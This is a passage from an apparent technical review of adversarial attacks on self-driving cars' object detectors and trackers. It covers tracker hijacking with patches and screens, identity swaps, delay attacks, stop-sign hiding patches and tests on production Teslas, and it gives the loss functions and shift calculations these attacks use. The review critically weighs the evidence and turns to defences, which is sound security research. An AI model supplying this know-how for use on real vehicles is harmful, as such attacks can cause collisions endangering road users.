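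Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, tested trackers more directly. They combined YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with SORT and three of its successors in a driving simulator, and altered every camera image for 300 consecutive frames so that the detectors reported many false objects. They scored the trackers by higher-order tracking accuracy (HOTA),

HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy),

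where association accuracy measures how consistently a tracker keeps each object's identity. With YOLOv3, the score fell from 53–56% to 15–17%, and with YOLOv4 it fell to 25–27%. In the worst case, the trackers made almost nine errors for every real object.

Wu and colleagues conclude that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise a tracker. This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' work, because the attack lasted 300 frames, five times the 60 they considered necessary at 30 frames a second. The attack refined its alteration of the images by one step per frame, so at first it produced few false boxes and largely didn't affect the trackers. It also requires control over the camera's digital images, which a printed patch does not provide. A second version, which used one fixed alteration for all frames, did less damage. Most of its false objects were birds or chairs, which software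 that tracks only vehicles would often discard.

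## Hijacking the tracker instead of hiding the object

A tracker relies on its own prediction when an object's box disappears for a moment, but it accepts a box that appears slightly to one side, because real objects move and detectors are imprecise. Jia and colleagues based tracker hijacking on this difference. The attacker moves the detected box of a real object for a few frames, which gives the track a false velocity, and the track keeps drifting after the attack stops.

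### How two misplaced boxes can detach a track

The attack begins while the self-driving car is tracking an object, such as the car ahead. A patch on the back of that car makes the detector drop the true box and report a similar one a little to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and updates the track's position and velocity to follow it. Once the attack stops, the detector reports the true box again, but that box no longer matches the track if the track has drifted far enough.

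The tracker then keeps the drifting track for R frames (the reserved age), so the planner receives a false report of a car moving sideways. It also treats the real car as a new object and gives it a track only after H frames (the hit count).

The attacker can't shift the box by any distance, because the tracker rejects a match with too little overlap. Take two boxes of equal size and width w, one of them s pixels to the side of the other. They share a strip of width w − s and together cover a width of w + s, so

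IoU = (w − s) / (w + s).

If the tracker requires an IoU of at least t, the largest shift it accepts is

s = w · (1 − t) / (1 + t).

For a box 100 pixels wide and a threshold of 0.5, that is 33 pixels.

Suppose this box is centred at 600 pixels and stays still in the image. As in the earlier example of a Kalman filter, half of each deviation goes into the track's position (K₁ = 0.5) and a tenth into its velocity (K₂ = 0.1 per frame). In every attacked frame, the attacker places the false box 33 pixels to the right of the predicted one:

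| Frames attacked | False velocity (pixels per frame) | Next predicted position (pixels) | IoU with the true box | When the true box returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 620 | 0.67 | it matches, and the track recovers |
| 2 | 6.7 | 643 | 0.40 | it no longer matches |
| 3 | 10.0 | 670 | 0.18 | it no longer matches |

Two frames are enough here. The track then drifts another 400 pixels before the tracker deletes it when R = 60, but only 40 pixels with Apollo's R = 6.

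A filter that follows detections more closely is easier to hijack. With K₁ at 0.8 and K₂ at 0.3, a single false box would move the prediction to 637 pixels and detach the track. Changing the IoU threshold makes no difference in this simple model, because a stricter threshold reduces both the shift an attacker can make and the drift needed for the track to lose the true box.

The attacker needs to fabricate only one shifted box. That box gives the track a false velocity, so hiding the car afterward is enough to let the track drift. In the example this takes five more frames, because the velocity from a single false box is low.

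### Finding the position and producing the box

Jia and colleagues choose the shift δ that maximises

M(box + δ, track),

subject to M(box + δ, track) ≤ m and IoU(box + δ, patch) > γ.

M is the cost of matching the shifted box to the track, which rises as their overlap shrinks, and m is the highest cost the tracker accepts. The second condition keeps the false box over part of the patch, because a patch most easily affects nearby predictions. The algorithm moves the box step by step in the chosen direction and stops at the last position that meets both conditions.

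The patch then has to make the detector report this box and no other. Its pixels minimise L₁ + λ · L₂, where

L₁ = Σᵢ [ Cᵢ² − CE(pᵢ) ]

L₂ = Σᵢ [ (xᵢ − x)² + (yᵢ − y)² + (√wᵢ − √w)² + (√hᵢ − √h)² + (1 − Cᵢ)² + CE(pᵢ) ].

L₁ erases the true box and L₂ fabricates the false one, which has its centre at (x, y), width w and height h. Cᵢ is the confidence of candidate box i, and the cross-entropy CE(pᵢ) is large when the detector gives the box a low probability of being a car. Both sums cover the candidate boxes that contain the centre of the false box.

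The two terms conflict, because L₁ lowers the confidence of these boxes and L₂ raises it. Looking only at confidence, the loss is C² + λ(1 − C)², which is lowest at

C = λ / (1 + λ).

This gives a confidence of 0.09 for λ = 0.1, 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.91 for λ = 10. Both the false box and the true one therefore tend to disappear when λ is low and remain when it is high. Jia and colleagues set λ to zero after the first attacked frame, which removes L₂ and leaves an ordinary hiding attack.

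### Moving a car into the lane or out of it

Jia and colleagues describe two uses of the attack. In a move-in attack, the patch is on a car parked at the roadside, and the attack makes the car's track drift towards the middle of the road. This resembles a vehicle cutting in, so the self-driving car may brake hard and a vehicle behind may hit it. With R = 60 at 30 frames a second, the false track lasts two seconds.

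In a move-out attack, the patch is on the back of the car ahead. That car's track drifts off the road, so the lane seems clear and the self-driving car may hit the real car. This effect lasts a much shorter time, because the real car gets a new track after H frames. With H = 6 that takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers less than 3 metres. Unless the two cars are already very close, the attacker has to keep the true box hidden for longer or repeat the attack.

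To test both, the researchers sampled 100 clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of driving videos, and hand-picked ten suitable clips for each scenario. The detector was YOLOv3, and the tracker used a Kalman filter and Hungarian matching.

Hijacking took two to three frames on average, whether the tracker used R = 60 and H = 6 or R = 5 and H = 2. With three frames, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most about 25% for only hiding the object. Move-in attacks needed fewer frames than move-out attacks. A parked car's box already moves outwards in the image as the self-driving car approaches, so a shift towards the road changes its velocity more.

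Attacking a single frame succeeded in 50% of the 20 clips when the noise setting cov was 0.1 and in 30% when it was 0.01. This is surprising because a lower cov makes the track follow the false box more closely, which should help the attacker. However, the difference is only four clips.

The success criterion, the same as in their hiding test, is also lenient. An attack counts as a success if the track loses its object, even if the track doesn't drift far enough to affect the car's driving.

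### Whether the patches worked

All of these tests were digital. Jia and colleagues report the near-100% rate for cases where three frames "are successfully attacked", so it describes how a tracker reacts to misplaced boxes, not how often a patch can misplace them.

*WIP*, a 2023 work-in-progress paper by Ma, Wang and colleagues, pointed out that Jia and colleagues had never evaluated their method of making patches. In *ControlLoc* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues added that the original evaluation had relied on boxes set by hand. When they followed the patch method in the original paper's appendix, the attack succeeded 20.69% of the time on digital images and never in physical tests. Qi Alfred Chen is an author of all three papers, so a simple misreading of the original experiment is unlikely.

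The digital reproduction used Apollo's tracker and four detectors. The attack succeeded 8.3% of the time against YOLOX, a newer version of YOLO, and 24.8% of the time against the other three. These figures seem to be averages over three values of λ, so the attack probably succeeded more often at the best value. The failures were consistent with the conflict between L₁ and L₂. With a low λ the box disappeared, and with a high λ it barely moved or the detector reported several boxes.

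Nobody disputes that a few misplaced bounding boxes can pull a track away from its object. But from 2019 until the later papers, there was no good evidence that an attacker could produce those boxes with a patch.

### Optimising one loss at a time

*WIP* proposed a way to avoid the conflict between the two losses. The attack picks one candidate box that is already close to the desired position and shape, then checks at every step whether it survives non-maximum suppression. If it doesn't, the optimiser only raises the box's score and lowers those of its neighbours. If it does, the optimiser changes only the box's position and size. With two attacked frames per clip, this hijacked the track in 90% of cases with YOLOv3 and 80% with Apollo's camera detector, but the test used only ten clips, all digital.

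ControlLoc extends this method. A short preliminary optimisation finds the part of the vehicle's rear where changes to the image affect the detector most, and the patch goes there. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with the chosen location and 20% with a random one.

ControlLoc uses a simpler target position than the original attack. It shifts the true box sideways until its IoU with the original box falls to a typical matching threshold. The attacker therefore needs to know the tracker's approximate matching threshold, but not which Kalman filter it uses. The attack still requires white-box access to the detector.

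The method then separates the candidate boxes into those to erase and those to fabricate, so the two aims no longer act on the same boxes. It uses two losses:

L_score = mean of c² over the boxes to erase + μ · mean of (1 − c)² over the boxes to fabricate

L_position = mean of [ −ln IoU(box, target) + β · (distance between centres)² ] over the boxes to fabricate.

Here c is a box's confidence, and μ and β are weights. Boxes to erase stop counting toward the loss once their confidence is below the detector's threshold. The optimiser reduces L_score until only the false box is left after non-maximum suppression, then switches to L_position. If the true box comes back, the optimiser returns to L_score.

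Ma and colleagues compared this with minimising a weighted sum of the two losses. The false box starts with such a low score that its gradient is weak, so its score hardly rose with weights of 1, 10 and 100 on the score loss. With a weight of 1,000, the score rose, but the box did not reach the right position.

Ma and colleagues used a screen on the back of a car, because the attack needs a pattern that changes between frames and a printed patch can't change. The screen plays an ordinary advertisement with four altered frames, one to move the box and three to hide it. These patterns have to work only briefly and at about one distance, whereas a printed patch that hides a stop sign has to work over most of the approach.

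### ControlLoc on recordings, on the road and in simulation

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on digital images, pairing each of four detectors with each of four trackers on clips from Berkeley Deep Drive and KITTI. The attack succeeded in 98.1% of 640 cases, and successful attacks took 2.8 frames on average. It succeeded least often against YOLOX among the detectors (95.1%) and Apollo's among the trackers (96.9%). The researchers had optimised the patches only against the detectors, so one patch can work with several trackers. They also surveyed 15 leading trackers with public code and found that 87% create and delete tracks in the way the attack exploits.

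For the physical test, they drove towards a car with a 32-inch screen on its back and recorded video from four sideways positions about a metre apart. They filmed against six backgrounds and in three kinds of light, with five clips for each combination, and then ran Apollo's detector and tracker on the recordings. Averaged over the backgrounds, the success rates were:

| Camera position | Aim | Sunny (%) | Cloudy (%) | Night (%) |
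|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, smallest sideways distance | move out | 60 | 70 | 53 |
| 2 | move out | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| 3 | move in | 80 | 97 | 87 |
| 4, largest sideways distance | move in | 77 | 100 | 80 |

The overall average is 79%. The screen looked dim in sunlight and caused glare at night. The attack worked least well from position 1, the closest to directly behind the other car, where failing to track that car would be most dangerous.

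These results are much better than any previously shown for hijacking with a patch, and a physical test with 360 clips is unusually thorough. But the software only processed recordings and did not control the car.

To estimate the effect on driving, Ma and colleagues ran Apollo in a simulator. They fed it a track whose drift matched the speed, distance and duration measured in the physical test, rather than simulating the screen. The abstract reports collisions in 72.5% of runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3%. The detailed results section gives lower figures, 72.1% for move-out attacks and 82.9% for move-in attacks. There were no collisions or unnecessary emergency stops in runs without an attack.

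Both attacks depended on the self-driving car's speed. At 10 km/h, a move-out attack often wore off before the car reached the vehicle ahead. A move-in attack was less effective at high speed because the car could pass the parked vehicle before the false track had moved far enough into the car's lane.

The simulation therefore measures only what happens after a successful hijacking. If the 71% chance of moving a track out and the 72% chance of a collision were independent, the overall chance of a collision would be about 51%. Ma and colleagues did not test commercial cars, and they cite earlier work in which such attacks generally had little effect on these cars.

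### Trackers that search for an object's appearance

Jia and colleagues' tracker hijacking needs a track whose velocity a false box can change. Siamese trackers instead compare a stored picture of one object with each new image and produce a heatmap of where the object probably is. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) describes AttrackZone, an attack on these trackers that projects faint patterns onto the surroundings to shift the heatmap away from the object. AttrackZone uses a 3D point cloud of the scene to find surfaces that a projector can reach, which rules out the sky.

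AttrackZone succeeded in 92% of cases overall and in 81% to 89% of real-world tests, after an average of 0.3 to 3 seconds of projection. In an example from *Demo* (2023), a short paper by the same team, light projected onto the back of a truck moves the truck's bounding box off the road. The attack needs darkness, and the Siamese trackers it targets follow only one object. *WIP* notes that self-driving systems have to follow many objects at once, and that its authors know of none that uses a Siamese tracker directly. AttrackZone is therefore better evidence of a danger to security cameras than to self-driving cars.

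### Exchanging the identities of two objects

Other attacks leave the boxes roughly in place but make the tracker confuse two objects. This can affect driving because the prediction module uses each track's history. If the tracker swaps the tracks of a pedestrian walking along the pavement and another walking towards the road, the software may predict the wrong path for both.

*Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) introduced TraSw, which makes a tracker confuse pedestrians whose paths cross. TraSw slightly alters the video frames so that both the positions and the appearance of the two people mislead the matching step. Against the pedestrian trackers FairMOT and ByteTrack, it succeeded over 95% of the time and altered only four frames on average. But the attacker has to edit the digital video. *PapMOT* (Long, 2025) attacks the same two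 trackers with an adversarial patch, which is easier to use in the physical world.

F&F, an attack from 2023, erases the true box and fabricates several boxes of similar size around it. Each fabricated box starts its own track, and when the true box returns, it joins one of these tracks and gets a new identity. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) point out that F&F works only on digital images and fails against advanced trackers that also compare appearance. The random movement of the false boxes could also reveal the attack.

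Wang and colleagues' own attack, AdvTraj, doesn't fool the detector at all. (They posted the paper in December 2025, but the IEEE version dates from 2024.) The attacker is a person or vehicle that the system detects correctly, and only has to move in a way the Kalman filter doesn't expect. If d is the distance between a detected box and a predicted one, the tracker exchanges attacker a and target b when

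d(a, prediction for b) + d(b, prediction for a) < d(a, prediction for a) + d(b, prediction for b).

For example, the attacker hurries toward a pedestrian from behind and stops abruptly. The filter predicts that the attacker will keep moving and end up near the pedestrian, so the tracker may assign the attacker's track to the pedestrian. An attacker who starts in front can wait until the pedestrian passes and then speed up.

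In simulated driving scenes, SORT swapped the identities of computer-controlled walkers in every attack run, and five other trackers did so in 45% to 85% of runs. When the walkers crossed paths without an attack, the trackers mixed them up in 2% to 16% of runs. The attack worked much less often when people performed the two simple manoeuvres in front of a real car's camera. When both people wore similar clothes, the trackers swapped their identities in 0% to 45% of attempts, depending on the tracker, compared with 0% to 20% without an attack.

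The people couldn't time their movements as precisely, and one walker sometimes hid the other from the camera. The frame rate may also explain part of the gap. The simulation used 10 frames a second and the real camera 30, so a sudden stop caused a larger prediction error per frame in the simulation. Wang and colleagues did not test whether swapping identities would make a car brake or collide.

### Flooding the tracker

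An attacker can also overload the tracker. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made it process so many false tracks that the car reacted too late. *SlowPerception* had the same aim a year later. Earlier delay attacks flooded the detector, but the software usually limits detections to some number D per frame. The tracker keeps each track for R frames after its last detection, so it can hold up to R · D tracks. SlowTrack makes false boxes appear in one region of the image for H frames, long enough to start their tracks, and then moves to the next region. It returns to each region before R frames have passed, so the tracker never deletes the tracks.

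With SORT and YOLOv5 on one graphics card, SlowTrack raised the processing time per frame from about 21 milliseconds to 1,082, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 15 metres. The stronger of two detector-only attacks raised it to 411. When Ma and colleagues added delays of this kind to Apollo in a simulator, the car crashed in an average of 95% of runs with SlowTrack, 41% with the stronger detector-only attack and 20% with the other. The paper's introduction gives 70% for SlowTrack, but its table supports 95%. The attack changes the whole digital image, and the researchers left open whether it would work in the physical world.

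In their November 2026 comparison, Wu and colleagues tested an attack that floods the tracker with false boxes to damage tracking accuracy rather than cause delay. Their loss raises the confidence of all candidate boxes and shrinks them, so that they overlap less and non-maximum suppression removes fewer. With the same detector, the tracking scores (HOTA) of all four trackers were within about two points of each other, while replacing YOLOv3 with YOLOv4 raised them by about ten. When false boxes fill hundreds of consecutive frames, robustness therefore seems to depend mainly on the detector. The comparison did not include hijacking, in which the attacker alters only a few frames and the tracker's own filter causes most of the damage.

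Some newer trackers have no separate Kalman filter to mislead. A single network passes a learned description of each object, called a query, from one frame to the next and uses it to find the object again. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, argue that hijacking and F&F do not carry over to this design. They also expect the network to smooth out errors in single frames. But an error that enters a query can persist, because each query depends on the previous one.

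Bouzidi and colleagues' own attack, FADE, exploits two features of these networks. The networks have a fixed number of queries, so persistent false objects can use up those that real objects need. They also store descriptions of the objects they track, which FADE can corrupt until the network no longer recognises those objects. FADE lowered HOTA by up to about 30 points and increased identity switches more than tenfold. It was tested on general tracking benchmarks, with digital changes and simulated camera interference, so its effect on a self-driving car is unknown.

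## What detection attacks do to a whole car

ControlLoc caused collisions and emergency braking in simulation by hijacking a track. This requires a screen that changes its pattern, whereas the older stop-sign attacks need only a printed patch. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested whether such patches make a complete driving system run a stop sign.

### Old stop-sign attacks in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues chose the most effective published attack for each of four detectors, drawing on RP2 by Eykholt and colleagues, the hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues, and FTE, which Wei Jia's team published in 2022. None of the original code was public, so they rebuilt RP2 and FTE and, for the hiding attack, printed sign images that Zhao's team had shared. In a repeat of RP2's original outdoor test, the rebuilt version hid the sign in 61.0% of frames, close to the original 63.5%.

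The researchers used their roadside films of each sign to measure how often each detector found it in nine distance ranges between 45 and 4 metres. They then simulated a car driving towards a stop sign in a virtual San Francisco. In each frame, the software used the sign's true position in the simulator as the detection, and randomly deleted it at the rate at which the real detector had missed the printed sign at that distance. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's planner and a controller from openpilot.

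For each attack, the car made ten runs at each of 40, 48 and 56 km/h (25, 30 and 35 mph). A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line. The attacks' average per-frame success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but no attack caused a violation. The tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached its braking distance. At 48 km/h, this distance is about 15 metres with hard braking, and YOLOv3 still detected the sign despite Zhao's patch in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

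The 71.2% belongs to RP2 on YOLOv2, and it greatly overstates what the patch did. It is the mean over the nine distance ranges and counts every miss as a success, even where the detector also misses an ordinary sign:

| Distance (m) | Ordinary sign detected (%) | Sign with RP2 patch detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25–45 | 0 | 0 |
| 20–25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 15–20 | 31.3 | 34.6 |
| 10–15 | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| 5–10 | 100 | 90.0 |
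| 4–5 | 100 | 58.2 |

Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The patch helped the attacker only in the last 10 metres, when a car at 40 km/h can no longer stop in time.

Ten runs per setting is also a small sample. An attack that caused violations in 25% of runs would have a 6% chance of causing none in ten. The comparison covers only the speeds at which the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign, which excludes YOLOv2 at the two higher speeds and YOLOv3 at the highest.

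### A patch designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks with a method called SysAdv, which makes two changes to expectation over transformation (EOT). The first concerns the sizes at which the optimiser simulates the sign. Earlier attacks chose sizes uniformly, so every size in pixels was equally likely. But a sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car driving at constant speed sees a small sign for most of its approach. By the time the sign has grown to s pixels, the camera has recorded

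F(s) = (D₀ − L · f / s) · η / v

frames, where D₀ is the starting distance, L the sign's real size, f the focal length in pixels, η the frame rate and v the car's speed. The derivative of F is η · L · f / (v · s²), so the probability of each size is proportional to 1/s².

For a 76 cm sign and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the difference is large:

| Distance (m) | Size of the sign (pixels) | Share of frames in a real approach (%) | Share of simulated views with uniform sizes (%) |
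|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | 19–38 | 57 | 14 |
| 10–20 | 38–76 | 29 | 29 |
| 5–10 | 76–152 | 14 | 57 |

The older attacks therefore spent most of their optimisation on the last few metres.

The second change limits SysAdv to the distances that affect whether the car stops, from where the detector first finds an ordinary sign down to the shortest braking distance. A narrower range also makes the patch easier to optimise. In a simulated test of RP2 on YOLOv2, a patch optimised for signs of 30 to 100 pixels succeeded in 68.3% of frames at 10 to 15 metres. A patch optimised for 30 to 416 pixels never succeeded at that distance, but at 4 to 5 metres it succeeded in 98.6% of frames, compared with 6.7% for the first patch.

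The researchers printed the new patches, filmed them the same way and repeated the simulation. The table shows the share of runs in which the car ran the sign. With the old patches, that share was 0% in every case.

| Attack and detector | Per-frame success at distances that matter, old patch (%) | The same, new patch (%) | Violations at 40 km/h (%) | At 48 km/h (%) | At 56 km/h (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
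| RP2, YOLOv2 | 33.1 | 84.6 | 100 | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 33.8 | 65.6 | 40 | 100 | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 26.6 | 57.4 | 10 | 80 | 100 |

The average rise is about 70 percentage points. Each change alone was much less effective, with violations in 20% of runs for the realistic sizes and 28% for the restricted range.

The new patches prevent the tracker from starting a track in time for the car to brake. At 56 km/h, the car needs about 20 metres to brake hard, and the new YOLOv5 patch hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 35 and 20 metres. The car covers this stretch in roughly a second, during which the tracker receives almost no detections. Over the whole approach, the patch's average success rate was 62.3%, lower than the 71.2% average of the RP2 patch that never caused a violation.

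Slower cars were safer because they could still stop if they detected the sign late. At 40 km/h, a car can stop within about 10 metres. The new YOLOv5 patch hid the sign in only 4% of frames at 10 to 15 metres and caused no violations at that speed. The 10% in the table comes from a version with an added penalty for abrupt colour changes. That version worked better close up.

### Tracker settings, braking and pedestrians

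The tracker's settings made little difference to the new patch. Wang and colleagues tested the YOLOv5 attack at 56 km/h with three combinations of hit count (H) and reserved age (R), and with two braking strengths, in metres per second squared:

| Setting | H | R | Old patch, braking at 6.0 (%) | Old patch, braking at 3.4 (%) | New patch, braking at 6.0 (%) | New patch, braking at 3.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
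| Apollo | 4 | 6 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| Rule of Zhu and colleagues, 20 frames a second | 4 | 40 | 0 | about 40 | 100 | 100 |

Keeping tracks for 40 frames instead of 6 did not protect the car, because it had no track of the sign. The 98% argument therefore does not apply to a hiding attack that keeps the sign hidden until the car is too close to stop, even if the attack does not use hijacking.

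The old patch did cause violations when the car braked more gently, so the conclusion that earlier attacks had no effect on the car depends partly on assuming hard braking. The differences between the three settings are too small to interpret because each percentage comes from ten runs.

The results for gentle braking are also hard to reconcile with the distances. A car at 56 km/h that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared needs 36 metres to stop. YOLOv5 found the sign with the old patch in only 4% of frames at 30 to 35 metres, yet the car stopped in at least half of the runs. The simulated car probably braked harder than it was set to.

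Hiding a pedestrian was easier than hiding a stop sign. An existing T-shirt pattern made the simulated car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs across three detectors and three speeds, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. The claim that existing attacks fail against a whole car therefore applies to the stop-sign attacks, not to hiding attacks in general. However, the researchers added the T-shirt patterns to real videos digitally, and their comparison did not include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes.

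### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation draws each frame independently, but real detectors tend to miss a sign several frames in a row, which affects how soon a track starts. At 56 km/h and 20 frames a second, the car travels 5 metres in about six frames. With the old patch at 25 to 30 metres, YOLOv5 found the sign in 48% of frames. If these detections are independent, the chance of four in a row within six frames is 11%. If the detector finds the sign in either all six frames or none, the chance is 48%.

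Independent draws can therefore delay a track and make an attack look stronger, but they also make long unbroken runs of misses rarer, which makes it look weaker. The result for the new YOLOv5 patch depends less on the assumption of independence because the patch hid the sign in nearly every frame of the critical stretch.

The attacks were white-box, and the films were shot on sunny days. The car relied on its camera's detections, so the test did not cover other evidence of a junction, such as a map. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the attacks would work on a real self-driving car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites their findings as a reason to test attacks on real hardware that reacts to what it detects.

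### Sign recognition in production cars

Researchers usually test attacks on simulators and open-source systems because, as Chi and colleagues note, these cost less than buying a car and allow more trials. Ningfei Wang, who led the 2023 study, also led the first large-scale test on production cars, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The team borrowed or rented four popular models from 2023 and 2024. They list five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but do not identify the four they tested.

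These cars recognise signs and show them to the driver. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both. Because the cars' software was secret, the team optimised the three earlier attacks on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They then drove towards the printed signs at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park, three times for each of 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car.

Only two combinations worked. Each hid a stop sign in all three runs from the car that recognised both types of sign. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to unfamiliar models. FTE had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four here. The test did not include SysAdv, because nobody had shown that it transfers between models in the physical world.

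An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The test therefore measured a driver-assistance display, not whether a car would brake. The results also cover less of the market than Wang and colleagues suggest. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure includes every car sold by the five candidate brands.

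The researchers suspected that the cars keep signs in memory. To test this, they placed a sign in view of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there. A tracker with a reserved age of 60 frames drops an object after two seconds without a detection, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

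This memory makes hiding harder, because a single successful detection anywhere on the approach can be enough. It makes fabrication easier for the same reason. Wang and colleagues estimate the success of each attack as

hiding = Π fᵢ^(d / (n · v · t))

fabrication = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d / (n · v · t)).

Here d is the distance from which the system can detect an ordinary sign, divided into n ranges, and fᵢ is the attack's per-frame success rate in range i. The speed of the car is v, and t is the time the system needs to memorise a sign. The exponent is the number of chances to memorise the sign in each range. If there are five chances in total and the attack succeeds half the time, hiding works in 0.5⁵, or 3%, of approaches and fabrication in 97%.

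For white-box attacks measured outdoors, the formula lowers the estimated success rate of RP2 from 56.8% to 6.6% and of Zhao's hiding attack from 87.1% to 45.1%. Per frame, Zhao's hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as the fabrication attack, but with memory the fabrication attack succeeds more often, at 87.6%. Zhao and colleagues had designed a nested pattern to make false signs work at more distances, but with memory it is almost unnecessary. Adding it to RP2's fabrication attack raised the per-frame rate by 22 percentage points but the estimate with memory by less than two.

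Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars, because the car without memory resisted every attack and the only car fooled had memory. Differences between the detectors may matter just as much. The advantage for fabrication has so far only been calculated, because the researchers did not test false signs on the four cars.

### Earlier demonstrations on Teslas

Two older tests did change how a production car drove. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, attacked the lane recognition of a Tesla Model S. Hiding a lane line required patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, but a few small stickers on the road at a junction made the car detect a line that wasn't there. With automatic steering on, the car followed this false line into the oncoming lane.

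Tencent Keen Security Lab suspected that Tesla had trained the system on many broken and partly covered lines. This would explain both results, since a system that can fill in gaps in a real line may also connect a few stickers into a false one. The software kept a history of the lanes it had found, but a history does not help against stickers that stay in place. Tesla replied that the attack was not a real-world concern because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so.

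A year later, researchers at the security company McAfee got two 2016 Teslas to read a 35 mph sign as 85 by using about 5 cm of black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the "3". *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how they started with several optimised stickers and removed them one by one before finding that the tape was enough. When the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked.

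The affected cars used an older Mobileye camera. A 2020 car with the newest version did not make the mistake, though McAfee's testing of it was very limited. Fortune (2020) reported that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016.

The tape and the road stickers changed how the car drove because its software acted directly on what it read. Both stayed in place as the car approached, so waiting for several consistent frames would not have exposed them. These results apply to specific hardware and software from years ago and do not show that current models have the same faults.

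### Driving models without a separate tracker

End-to-end models, which plan a path directly from camera images, have no separate tracker to absorb errors. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four recent such models. Each model uses the camera images to score a fixed set of up to 16,384 candidate paths. The car follows the highest-scoring path, and no later check rejects a dangerous one.

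An attacker only has to make an unsafe path outscore the safe ones. If a safe path scores 2.1 and a path into another car scores 2.0, a shift of just over 0.1 is enough. Choosing the highest-scoring path has no usable gradient, so the attack replaces this step with a weighted average of all paths, in which higher-scoring paths count more. It then alters the image to push this average path too far forward, off the road, or into sudden braking.

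When the front camera's image was changed by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, the planned paths led to collisions in 26% to 51% of test scenes, depending on the model. Two of the models also estimate each path's collision risk, but from the same altered images.

The attack requires white-box access to the model and control over the camera's digital image. Computing the change takes one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres. An attacker therefore could not compute a new change for every frame of a live drive. *UniAda* (2026) instead uses a single faint change that works on many images. It increased the steering errors of three end-to-end systems by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the closest earlier method did, but it also requires access to the digital image.

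*Beyond Crash* (2026) comes closer to a practical attack. Its method, JackZebra, displays patches that steer the car along a route the attacker has chosen. When the researchers used patches optimised on one family of models against two others, the car completed the planned manoeuvres in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the route. They also tested the attack on a physical vehicle platform, showing the patches on a phone screen. The steering changed with the displayed patch, and the vehicle completed the full sequence in both test environments.

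These models can also fail when their images are unaltered. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), the end-to-end models UniAD and VAD completed a simulated junction in normal traffic but crashed when other cars drove aggressively against them. A collision rate under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for the same scenes with unaltered images.

### Use outside research

Published evidence about malicious use on public roads is limited. In its 2019 reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the lab's report. A year later, McAfee called its own work "highly academic at this time" but accepted that someone could use such an attack to cause harm. Both statements are several years old, and Tesla had an interest in playing down the danger. Such attacks could also be hard to recognise afterwards, since a strip of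 tape on a sign can look like ordinary vandalism.

In a case from August 2026, someone used an adversarial pattern on a real car, but against surveillance cameras. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) reports that Flock's roadside cameras did not recognise the wrapped vehicle as a car. According to Benchmark.pl's *Nakleił na Toyotę Yaris "pelerynę niewidkę". AI nie wiedziała, co widzi* (2026), it was a Toyota Yaris, and the pattern came from a project called noRecognition. It is unknown whether such a wrap would also fool a self-driving car's detector. If it did, it could do so from the first frame, before a track exists.

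## Defences for detectors and trackers

Some defences make the detector harder to fool in a single image, and others compare its output over several frames. Most of them address attacks that hide an object or change its label, and few address attacks that shift its bounding box.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images with correct labels to the training data, so that the detector learns to find an object despite an adversarial patch. It does not guarantee that the detector will resist an attack, but the finished detector runs as fast as before.

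The protection from adversarial training depends on which attacks the training covers. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small version of YOLOv5 on images of stop signs with patches. This cut the success rate of the RP2 attack from 70.1% to 15.3% and that of the FTE attack from 85.1% to 18.7%. It also reduced the success of patches on cars and near traffic lights by a third to a half. But the success rate of a square patch on people rose from 58.7% to 64.6%, and the detector's mAP on normal images fell from 56.2 to 53.9.

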